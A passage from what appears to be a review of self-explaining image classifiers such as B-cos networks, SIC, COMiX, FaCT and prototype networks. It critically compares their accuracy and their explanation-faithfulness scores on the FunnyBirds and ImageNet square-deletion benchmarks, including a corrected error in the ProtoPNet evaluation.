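2. For each support vector v, a B-cos unit calculates the similarity s = ‖f‖ · cos²(f, v).
3. For each class, the network adds up the three similarities, divides the total by a constant T and adds a fixed constant b.

The logit is therefore b + (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/T. Suppose f has length 60, its cosines with a class's support vectors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, T is 10 and b is −5. The three support images contribute 4.86, 3.84 and 1.5, so the logit is 5.2. No support image can lower a logit, because neither f nor v contains negative numbers.

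After each pass through the training images, a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors of each class into three groups. The vector nearest the centre of each group becomes a support vector, so each support vector belongs to an actual training image, like a projected ProtoPNet prototype.

The user sees the support images and their scores, along with a contribution map for the new image and for each support image. The new image's map adds up to the logit minus b. A support image's map adds up to the length of its vector, because a vector is perfectly aligned with itself. However, the maps don't show which regions of the images correspond, so the user has to compare them and guess.

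Such guesses can be wrong. One photograph of a cat and a person got only low scores for "cat". *SIC* attributes this to the cat's hidden eye, since the support maps highlight cats' eyes. Under the formula, the scores could also be low because the person's features turned f away from the cat vectors. If a cat alone scored 6, adding an equally strong unrelated feature would lower the score to 4.2, and the map for "cat" might not show why.

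The table gives accuracies in per cent. The models use a ResNet-50 backbone for the first two datasets and a DenseNet-121 for the X-rays. A Pascal VOC photograph can show several kinds of object.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | B-cos network | SIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 87.2 | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| Pascal VOC | 96.7 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 79.8 | 78.7 | 79.1 |

Accuracy clearly drops only on the dog breeds. The Pascal VOC figures are hard to interpret, because most of the 20 classes are absent from any one photograph and a network probably gets credit for each class it correctly marks as absent. On cropped bird photographs from CUB-200-2011, SIC reached 79.8%.

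In the FunnyBirds tests, SIC scored higher than the plain B-cos network on ranking parts by their effect on the output (0.72 against 0.69), keeping the same prediction when only the important parts remained (0.98 against 0.88) and ignoring the background (0.99 against 0.87). Both networks produce their explanation maps in the same way, so the gains probably come from what SIC learned.

The developers ran no user study, but the support maps helped them find faults. One support image for "monitor" also highlighted a keyboard. In the X-ray network, the map of one support image covered almost the whole picture, and that image's vector was close to one from the other class.

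### Training images that vote on single features

Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, match separate features of an image instead of its whole vector, so that each match can point to its own region. Before classification, they choose a few features for each class, namely those whose values give the most information about whether an image belongs to it. A new image then goes through these steps:

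1. A B-cos network calculates the image's features.
2. The training image with the most similar features overall supplies a provisional class.
3. For each chosen feature of that class, the program finds the training images whose values for that one feature are closest.
4. Each of these images votes for its own class, and the class with the most votes wins.

For each vote, the user sees the region that produced the feature in the new image and in the training image. The pixel contributions add up to the feature's value but not to a logit, because the output is a count of votes.

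A match in COMiX is weaker evidence of resemblance than it appears from the paired pictures. The match compares only one number from each image, and different patterns can produce the same number. If the feature is almost absent from the new image, the closest training images may also lack it.

The provisional class is also a gap in the explanation, because it determines which features can vote but depends on all the features, including those the user never sees. Sivaprasad and colleagues acknowledge that needing a provisional class is a limitation. They prove that two images with the same explanation must get the same prediction, but only by assuming that every vote agrees with the provisional class. Their example of a Bombay cat, with seven votes for the right breed and one for a boxer dog, violates this assumption.

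The next table gives accuracies in per cent with a vision transformer backbone.

| Dataset | Ordinary transformer | B-cos transformer | COMiX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 74.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 90.7 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Oxford Pets | 90.3 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet | 78.9 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

With each of four convolutional backbones, COMiX was at most 0.5 points less accurate on birds than the plain B-cos network. The voting images don't have to be the ones used to train the network. A hospital, for example, could use scans that its doctors had checked.

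In an insertion test, where higher is better, COMiX scored 0.74 and the best of six post-hoc methods scored 0.49. In the deletion test, where lower is better, COMiX did worst, with 0.121 against 0.110 for the best method. Sivaprasad and colleagues emphasise the insertion result, but they took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper instead of running all the methods on one network. The scores therefore reflect differences between classifiers as well as the quality of the explanations. The comparison also leaves out the plain B-cos map, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the voting. Sivaprasad and colleagues did not test the explanations with users.

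### Tracing concepts to pixels and to the logit

*FaCT* uses learned concepts instead of stored images. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to approximate each feature vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector serves as a concept.

FaCT places an autoencoder in the middle of a trained B-cos network, whose weights stay fixed. The autoencoder rebuilds the feature vectors from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, which all classes share. Usually, at most 16 or 32 concepts can be active at one position in the grid. The later layers calculate the logits from the rebuilt vectors alone, so any information the autoencoder loses can't affect the prediction.

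The autoencoder has no biases, so for any one image it acts as a matrix, like the B-cos layers around it. This gives two exact sums:

logit = sum of the concepts' contributions

concept activation = sum of the pixels' contributions

If a wheel concept has an activation of 4 at a single position and the later layers multiply it by 0.5, the concept contributes 2 to the logit for "school bus". A map can divide either number among the pixels. In a published example, a yellow concept accounted for 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. The same method works between layers, where an early concept for curves supplied 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels.

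On ImageNet, adding the autoencoder lowered the accuracy of B-cos networks by less than 3% in every architecture and layer tested. On CUB-200-2011, the loss was below 1% in the later layers. These losses are in addition to any accuracy the B-cos network had already lost relative to an ordinary network. The extra calculation took less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

To test FaCT's contributions, the researchers deleted concepts in order of importance on 400 ImageNet photographs. Ranking concepts by these contributions made the logit and the accuracy fall faster than ranking them by either of two post-hoc measures, slopes and Sobol indices. Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because they require many trial runs, and the dictionary was so large that the researchers used only an eighth of the usual sampling. The test checks only the step from concepts to logit, not whether the pixel map shows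 what a concept depends on.

In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after the researchers deleted only a few concepts. These concepts were active in every image, and the researchers suspect that they represent the average feature vector. Removing the biases may thus have caused the autoencoder to learn a substitute for them, much as some B-cos networks used the edges of the image. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, and FaCT's ranking still did best.

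### Measuring whether a concept is consistent

Earlier researchers had measured consistency with labelled body parts. Such labels leave out many things that a classifier can use, such as grass, a helmet or a ship's mast. *FaCT* therefore introduces the C²-score, which needs no labels:

1. The vision transformer DINOv2 supplies a feature vector for every pixel of an image.
2. The program averages these vectors, giving more weight to pixels that contribute more to the concept. The result describes what the concept responded to in that image.
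3. It compares these descriptions across pairs of images by cosine similarity, with more weight on images where the concept is strongly active.
4. It subtracts the result for a random map.

The subtraction matters because images of one class resemble each other anyway. Random maps scored 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class. A concept that applies to one class and has a raw score of 0.70 therefore drops to 0.30, while a shared concept with a raw score of 0.37 stays at about 0.37.

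In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts had an average consistency score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the channels of the plain B-cos network. They also scored higher than the concepts of two post-hoc methods: CRAFT, which splits an ordinary network's features into separate concepts for each class, and CRP, which treats each channel as a concept. But the score depends on a concept's map as well as the concept itself. CRAFT makes its maps by enlarging a small grid, so blur alone could lower its score.

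In a user study, 38 volunteers rated the interpretability of concepts from 1 to 5, based on ten images for each. They rated FaCT's concepts far higher than B-cos channels. Each volunteer's ratings of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the C²-score, and for 20 volunteers the correlation was above 0.7.

Raters scored early-layer concepts about 0.5 higher on average when the contribution maps were added. This is weak evidence that the maps helped if the average covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without them, as the published chart suggests. Some of those low scores would have been due to chance, so a new group of raters would probably have scored the same concepts higher even without the maps.

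### Exact maps and uncertain meanings

The B-cos layers largely solve the problem of locating a match in the image. Their map adds up to the similarity score, so a shifted grid can't cause it to place the evidence on an unrelated region, such as a patch of sky. But the map has the same limits as other B-cos maps, and a match can still depend on distant pixels, which a small receptive field would prevent.

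SIC's maps leave open what a match means. For one support image of a person, the map highlighted two ceiling lights. *SIC* suggests that the network had learned to detect human eyes. This is plausible, but the map shows only that the lights contributed. Similarly, if a network matched two birds' heads because of compression traces, an exact map could mark the heads without showing that the traces caused the match.

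A map can at least rule out some interpretations of a concept. The instructions for FaCT's user study gave the example of images that all contain something black. If the concept were "black", the map would mark the whole black area, not just a part of it. But the volunteers rated only whether they saw a clear concept, so the study doesn't show whether they saw the right one. *FaCT* states that a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee an interpretable concept. Its researchers also used a program to name concepts. For a concept they had described as limbs, the best of the program's three suggestions was "flexible".

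Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem more directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched autoencoder concepts with human-labelled concepts and checked the matches by changing the relevant attributes. Matching several autoencoder concepts to one human concept consistently worked better than pairing them one to one. A user who reads a single FaCT concept as "wheel" may therefore see only part of how the network represents wheels.

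Other work from 2026 builds exact or local explanations without B-cos layers. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) includes a network that compares BagNet-33 features with learned concept vectors and keeps the best match for each concept. Each match depends on a small patch, and each score has a name because the network is trained with concept labels. However, the patch may not show what a person would call by that name.

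IsoPartFormer, introduced in *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026), divides an object into six parts without part labels. It passes each part through a vision transformer separately, so that attention can't bring in information from elsewhere in the image, and then processes the parts in pairs. It compares every part and pair with a learned prototype for each class, and the results add up exactly to the logit.

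An exact sum doesn't by itself make an explanation faithful, so Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from 200 bird photographs and compared the effect on the output with each part's contribution according to the explanation. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the six other networks. They left a B-cos transformer out of this test because its explanations aren't organised into parts.

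They did compare its accuracy on birds, 75.1%, with the 90.7% of an IsoPartFormer of the same size. IsoPartFormer started from DINOv2, so the gap doesn't measure how much B-cos layers lower accuracy. Processing the parts separately lowered IsoPartFormer's accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars.

In a pilot study, 33 people used explanations to guess which of four classes a network had chosen. They were right 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer's explanations, 46.5% with ProtoViT's and 38.4% with GradCAM's. People therefore misjudged IsoPartFormer's answer almost half the time, even though every term in its explanations came only from the parts shown.

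## Benchmarks that compare the three designs

Most of the tests in the earlier sections suit only one kind of explanation. Consistency scores need prototypes, for example, and the grid pointing game needs a map of the pixels. Two benchmarks by the same three researchers score different designs on a common scale. They remove part of an image, measure how far the logit falls, and check whether the explanation predicted the fall. *FunnyBirds* tests all three designs on computer-generated birds. A follow-up from 2024 tests BagNet and B-cos on photographs but includes no prototype network.

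### How FunnyBirds scores an explanation

The researchers modelled four kinds of beak, three of eyes, four of feet, nine of tail and six of wings. These parts allow 2,592 combinations, from which the researchers drew 50 at random to be the species. To remove a part, the program renders the scene again without it.

To prepare the networks for missing parts, the researchers removed up to five random parts from the birds in half of the training images. A bird without a tail may match several species, so during training they counted every species that has all the remaining parts as equally correct.

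The program then converts each explanation into one importance score per part. For BagNet, B-cos and post-hoc attribution maps, it adds up the attribution of the part's pixels. ProtoPNet shows boxes, so the program first fills each box with the prototype's similarity score multiplied by its weight for the class. It adds the boxes of all the class's prototypes together to make a map, then scores the parts in the same way.

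Some of the scores also need a list of important parts. A part is listed if its share of the total attribution exceeds a threshold or, for ProtoPNet, if the boxes cover enough of it. The researchers chose the threshold that best balanced listing too few parts against listing too many.

Suppose a map gives the beak an importance of 4, the wings 3, the feet 2, the eyes 1 and the tail 0. With a threshold of 15%, the beak, wings and feet are on the list. Suppose also that the logit is 8, and that it falls by 3.0 when only the beak is removed, 0.5 for the wings, 2.0 for the feet, 1.0 for the eyes and 0.1 for the tail.

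**Completeness** is the average of two numbers. One is the mean of three checks on whether the list contains enough:

- The list should include a set of parts that identifies the species. If only one species has this beak together with these feet, listing both earns full marks.
- The network should give the same answer when only the listed parts remain.
- The network should give a different answer when the listed parts are gone.

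An explanation could pass all three by listing every part. The other number, distractibility, accounts for this by measuring the share of unimportant parts and background objects that the explanation leaves off the list. Something is unimportant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5%, which is 0.4 in the example. Only the tail is unimportant by this definition, and the explanation correctly leaves it out.

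**Correctness** compares the order of the importance scores with the order of the measured effects. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the two orders. In the example, the map ranks the wings second, but they have the fourth-largest effect, so the correlation is 0.7 and the score is 0.85. An explanation that ranked the parts at random would score 0.5 on average.

**Contrastivity** measures whether explanations for different classes point to different parts. The program picks two other species that each share exactly two parts with the bird, and the two pairs don't overlap. The explanation for each species should give more importance to the pair that species shares with the bird than to the other pair. Guessing would again score about 0.5.

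The overall score is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity. The researchers warn against reading too much into comparisons between different types of explanation, because there is no single right way to turn a box or a map into importance scores for the parts.

### The published results

The 2023 paper covers 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table shows the three self-explaining networks and some of the post-hoc methods. Chefer LRP traces relevance back through a vision transformer.

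| Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| GradCAM, VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Chefer LRP, ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| GradCAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

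BagNet had the highest overall score of the 24. The task suits it because each species is a combination of small parts, so a network can recognise the species by adding up evidence from individual patches. BagNet classified nearly all the test birds correctly, but on ImageNet it is much less accurate than ResNet-50.

In *FunnyBirds*, the B-cos network scored higher overall than every post-hoc method on an ordinary ResNet-50, but it led integrated gradients by only 0.01. The overall score varied by up to 0.023 between two training runs of the same convolutional network. The B-cos network's advantage in correctness (0.69 against 0.59) is more convincing. It was also more sensitive to the background. About 13% of the background objects lowered its logit by at least 5% when removed, compared with 1% or fewer for the other networks.

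Switching from one ordinary network to another affected scores about as much as switching to a self-explaining one. GradCAM, for example, scored 0.86 on VGG-16 and 0.69 on ResNet-50.

ProtoPNet scored far below BagNet and B-cos. The researchers attributed this to poorly placed boxes and to similarities that make no sense to people. They examined 1,000 of its matches and found that only 51% touched the same kind of part as the prototype. In another count, 26.3% of the matching patches touched no part of the bird, while 18.5% contained four or five parts. These figures fit the earlier findings about prototype networks, but they don't explain the correctness score.

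### An error in the ProtoPNet score

A correctness of 0.24 means a rank correlation of −0.52, so the explanation must have ranked the parts roughly in reverse order. An uninformative explanation would score about 0.5.

In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) at first blamed ProtoPNet's boxes. They replaced the boxes with the similarity maps from which ProtoPNet draws them, multiplied each map by its prototype's weight and added the maps together. The code for the ProtoPNet experiment was not yet public, so they wrote their own version and trained their own networks. With the summed maps, ProtoPNet scored 0.73 for correctness.

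After the original code appeared, they found an error in it and added a correction to their paper. Fixing the error raised the original network's correctness to 0.75 with the boxes unchanged. The table gives their corrected results. The last row is calculated from the others using the FunnyBirds formula.

| Score | Boxes, with the error | Boxes, corrected | Similarity maps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
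| Lists enough parts to identify the species | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same answer with only the listed parts | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Different answer without the listed parts | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Overall | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The error therefore accounts for 0.51 of the rise in correctness and the switch to maps for only 0.08. Opłatek and colleagues say that their conclusions still hold. Each change is still in the same direction, but much smaller than they first reported. In their original comparison, for example, switching to maps cut the score for keeping the same answer from 0.91 to 0.40.

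Boxes and maps give different scores because a box has the same value everywhere inside it. A part inside the box is scored as important even if the similarity there is low. In one example, a box that covered almost the whole bird gave the eyes an importance of 333, while the map gave them none. Boxes like this put too many parts on the list. That improves results on the three checks for listing enough parts, since a nearly complete bird is still easy to recognise, but it makes the order of importance less clear. Maps list fewer parts, so they do worse on those checks but order the parts more clearly.

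The network was the same in all three columns, so a FunnyBirds score depends on how the explanation is drawn and how the drawing is converted into numbers, as well as on the classifier. Those two choices could easily produce a difference of 0.05 between two designs.

The correction changes how the three designs compare. ProtoPNet's correctness is about level with BagNet's when the program uses boxes. When the program uses maps, ProtoPNet's correctness is higher than the best score in the 2023 table, 0.79. ProtoPNet still has the lowest overall score of the three, mainly because its explanations include unimportant parts and hardly distinguish between classes.

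Its high correctness can be consistent with the evidence that enlarged similarity maps often mark the wrong pixels. The test only measures whether five parts are in the right order, so a map can be off by some distance and still do well. It also removes whole parts, whereas Sacha and colleagues searched for the most damaging change outside a box.

Part size may also raise correctness scores. A map with the same value at every pixel would rank the parts by area, and it would score above 0.5 if larger parts tend to matter more to the network. The published tables don't include this baseline, which is needed to tell how much of any correctness score comes from size alone.

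ProtoPNet's result may also depend on its backbone. In the original tests by Opłatek and colleagues, correctness was 0.73 with ResNet-50, 0.48 with VGG-19 and 0.49 with DenseNet-169. They see a trade-off between correctness and accuracy, because the ResNet-50 version was the least accurate (93%, against 96% with VGG-19 and 97% with DenseNet-169). Three backbones are too few to establish a trade-off. The ResNet-50 version also had the lowest contrastivity (0.50, against 0.80 with VGG-19 and 0.67 with DenseNet-169). These figures come from their own version of the test, which gave quite different completeness scores from the corrected original code.

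In 2026, Janusz and colleagues still used ProtoPNet's uncorrected overall score of 0.48 when they compared it with ProtoQuant's 0.73. The corrected score of 0.69 or 0.74 would leave little or no gap. In a table, *SIC* rates BagNet's explanations as faithful, B-cos's as faithful with a reservation and ProtoPNet's as not faithful. These ratings are the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, and the corrected correctness scores alone would not support them.

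### Newer prototype networks on the same scale

Many recent benchmarks each compare networks of a single design, as Schlinge and colleagues did with three prototype networks. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) used FunnyBirds, so their results can be compared with those for BagNet and B-cos. They tested PIP-Net, ProtoViT, ST-ProtoPNet (another successor of ProtoPNet) and their own network, ProtoFM, which adds a small prototype layer to a large pretrained vision transformer whose weights stay fixed. They derived the importance of each part from maps, much as Opłatek and colleagues had done.

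ProtoFM's overall score was 0.92, higher than all 24 results from 2023. Its lead over BagNet is so small that the training run or the choice of map could explain it. The result still shows that a prototype network can do as well on this benchmark as the other two designs. But ProtoFM started from a much stronger pretrained network than those in the 2023 paper, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the prototypes.

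PIP-Net scored zero for contrastivity. Turbé and colleagues conclude that its prototypes often fail to highlight the features that distinguish one class from another. But random importances would score about 0.5, so a zero suggests a more systematic cause. One possible cause is ties, which the formula counts as failures. PIP-Net gives most prototypes no weight for most classes, so the explanation for a species that shares only two parts with the bird might be empty.

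The overall FunnyBirds score is a poor measure of whether a prototype has a stable meaning. When Turbé and colleagues left out one of ProtoFM's training terms, the consistency of its prototypes fell from 0.65 to 0.37, but the overall score fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. The benchmark's program adds up the contributions of all the prototypes before it scores them, so it can't detect that one prototype responds to beaks in one image and feet in another.

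Adding up the contributions of all prototypes also credits the explanation for prototypes that the user never sees. On FunnyBirds images, ProtoViT had an average of 504 prototypes with non-zero importance, but prototype networks usually display only three or four. According to Turbé and colleagues, the displayed prototypes often account for less than half of the prediction. They propose printing the exact percentage beside every explanation, which would be easy because the class score is a sum.

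### Photographs with one square missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, adapted the correctness test to ImageNet photographs. They could not remove a real bird's beak cleanly, so they deleted squares and trained the networks to expect this:

1. They divided each photograph into 16 equal squares.
2. They trained each pretrained network for another 30 epochs. In half of the training photographs, they replaced one random square with a constant value.
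3. For each test photograph, they deleted every square in turn and measured how far the logit of the correct class fell.
4. They added up the attribution in each square and calculated the rank correlation between the 16 totals and the 16 falls. The score is the average over all the test photographs.

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. RemOve-And-Retrain, by contrast, needs a new network for each attribution method, and the shape of the area it deletes can reveal the class. Random squares avoid this problem, and one network can serve every method.

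BagNet-33 scored 0.80 and the B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.31, while the best post-hoc method on an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.26. Hesse and colleagues conclude that self-explaining models do much better than standard ones. This is clearly true of BagNet, but the B-cos network's lead is modest, and its score is far below the 1.0 that a reader might expect of an exact explanation.

BagNet does well because deleting a square can change only the scores of the patches that overlap it, and its map shows those scores before the deletion. The match isn't perfect because the fall in the logit also depends on the same patches' scores after the deletion, when they contain some or all of the blank square.

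In a B-cos network, deleting a square can change the coefficients for the whole image, and the contribution map leaves out these indirect effects. The map can therefore score low on this test even if it adds up exactly to the logit.

In this test, a square's importance is the effect of deleting it while the others stay in place. A map made by measuring these effects would score 1.0 for any network. The definition is reasonable but can give odd results when evidence is redundant. Suppose two squares each show a dog's face, either face is enough for a logit of 5, and a square of grass adds 0.5. Deleting one face changes nothing, while deleting the grass lowers the logit by 0.5. The test would therefore rank the grass above both faces and give a lower score to a map that assigned more importance to the faces.

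Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only single deletions, and FunnyBirds uses the same simplification to measure correctness. This favours BagNet because its logit is an average of separate patch scores.

The ranking of methods hardly depended on the details of the test. Filling the deleted squares with random values instead of a constant gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99), and so did blurring them (0.96). Picard and colleagues had found that the fill-in value affects deletion rankings, but their networks had not been trained on images with deletions. With 64 squares instead of 16, the correlation was still 0.90, though most methods then scored close to zero. The test can't show whether a map is right within a square, so the finer detail of B-cos maps doesn't improve their score.

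### Whether the extra training changes the network

The extra training changes the weights, so the tested network differs slightly from the original. The table gives ImageNet accuracy before and after this training. The last two columns give accuracy on photographs that are each missing the one square whose removal hurts performance most.

| Network | Whole, before (%) | Whole, after (%) | Square missing, before (%) | Square missing, after (%) |
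|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| BagNet-33 | 64.2 | 68.4 | 47.4 | 55.2 |

Hesse and colleagues describe the training as a minor adjustment and support this with three comparisons on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The training changed the probability of the correct class by an average of 0.049 in ResNet-50 and 0.028 in VGG-16, whereas the two original networks differed from each other by 0.133. It also changed GradCAM maps much less than the maps differed between the two networks. A sample of channels responded to roughly the same images before and after the training.

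These results suggest that the networks kept most of what they had learned, although the change in ResNet-50 was more than a third of the difference between two separate architectures.

They ran these comparisons only on ordinary networks. BagNet-33 became 4.2 points more accurate, so the training must have changed its answers for at least 4% of the photographs. The score of 0.80 is therefore for a model that differs noticeably from the published BagNet. The original BagNet's map is just as exact, but nobody has shown that it would rank the squares equally well.

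The B-cos network's accuracy with a square missing rose by only 4.1 points, compared with 12.0 for ResNet-50. The network may rely on evidence concentrated in one square, or it may not have fully adapted to blank squares. In the second case, some of the measured effects would still come from the unnatural image, which could lower the network's score.

A developer can avoid the question by deploying the network that had the extra training, which is about as accurate as the original or better. The test then applies to the network in use. FunnyBirds needs no extra training because its networks are trained from the start on images of birds with missing parts, but they also differ from networks trained in the usual way.

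### Do the synthetic birds predict results on photographs?

The correctness scores from FunnyBirds are also based on rank correlations, so they can be converted to the scale of the later test. The table compares the two. All the post-hoc methods explain an ordinary ResNet-50. RISE hides random areas of the image and records the output.

| Explanation | FunnyBirds, five parts | Photographs, 16 squares |
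|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| B-cos | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| ProtoPNet, corrected, boxes | 0.50 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet, corrected, maps | 0.66 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GradCAM | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Input times gradient | 0.09 | 0.07 |

BagNet scores higher than B-cos in both tests, and B-cos scores higher than every post-hoc method on ResNet-50. The gap between BagNet and B-cos is much larger on photographs. One likely reason is that an invented bird is just a set of separate parts, so a network gains little by combining distant pixels. Combining them probably helps more on photographs, and BagNet is the only one of these networks that can't do it.

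Results on the birds predict less reliably which post-hoc method is best on the photographs. Across the 19 methods that Hesse and colleagues list for both tests, the two rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.67. For example, integrated gradients worked better with a zero baseline on the birds and with a random baseline on the photographs.

The scores also depend on the test. In the older kind of deletion test, which removes more and more of the image without extra training, GradCAM scored 0.54 and integrated gradients 0.16, but in the new test they scored almost the same. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a map calculated for the whole image becomes a poor guide once most of the image is gone. When they recalculated the maps after each deletion, integrated gradients did better than GradCAM even in the older test.

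For *FunnyBirds*, the researchers also tried real background images and textured parts. The scores hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions, so the researchers kept the simpler scenes. This suggests that the lack of textures and real backgrounds isn't the main difference between the birds and photographs. The experiment doesn't test harder differences, such as overlapping parts or backgrounds that help identify the class.

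The tests on photographs also suggest why the designs' scores differ. Removing batch normalisation and biases from ordinary networks improved the scores of almost all the post-hoc methods, while making the networks deeper or wider usually lowered them. B-cos networks also leave out the biases, so part of their lead may come from that and not from the alignment of their weights. The more accurate networks tested generally scored lower, but the B-cos ResNet-50 scored higher than the ordinary ResNet-50 and was only about one point less accurate.

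The question remains open for prototype networks. ProtoPNet's corrected scores on the birds are high, but it has no result on photographs in the same test. Nothing in the method prevents such a test, since the summed similarity maps of Opłatek and colleagues would supply a total for each square, and ProtoQuant has shown that a prototype network can reach useful accuracy on ImageNet.
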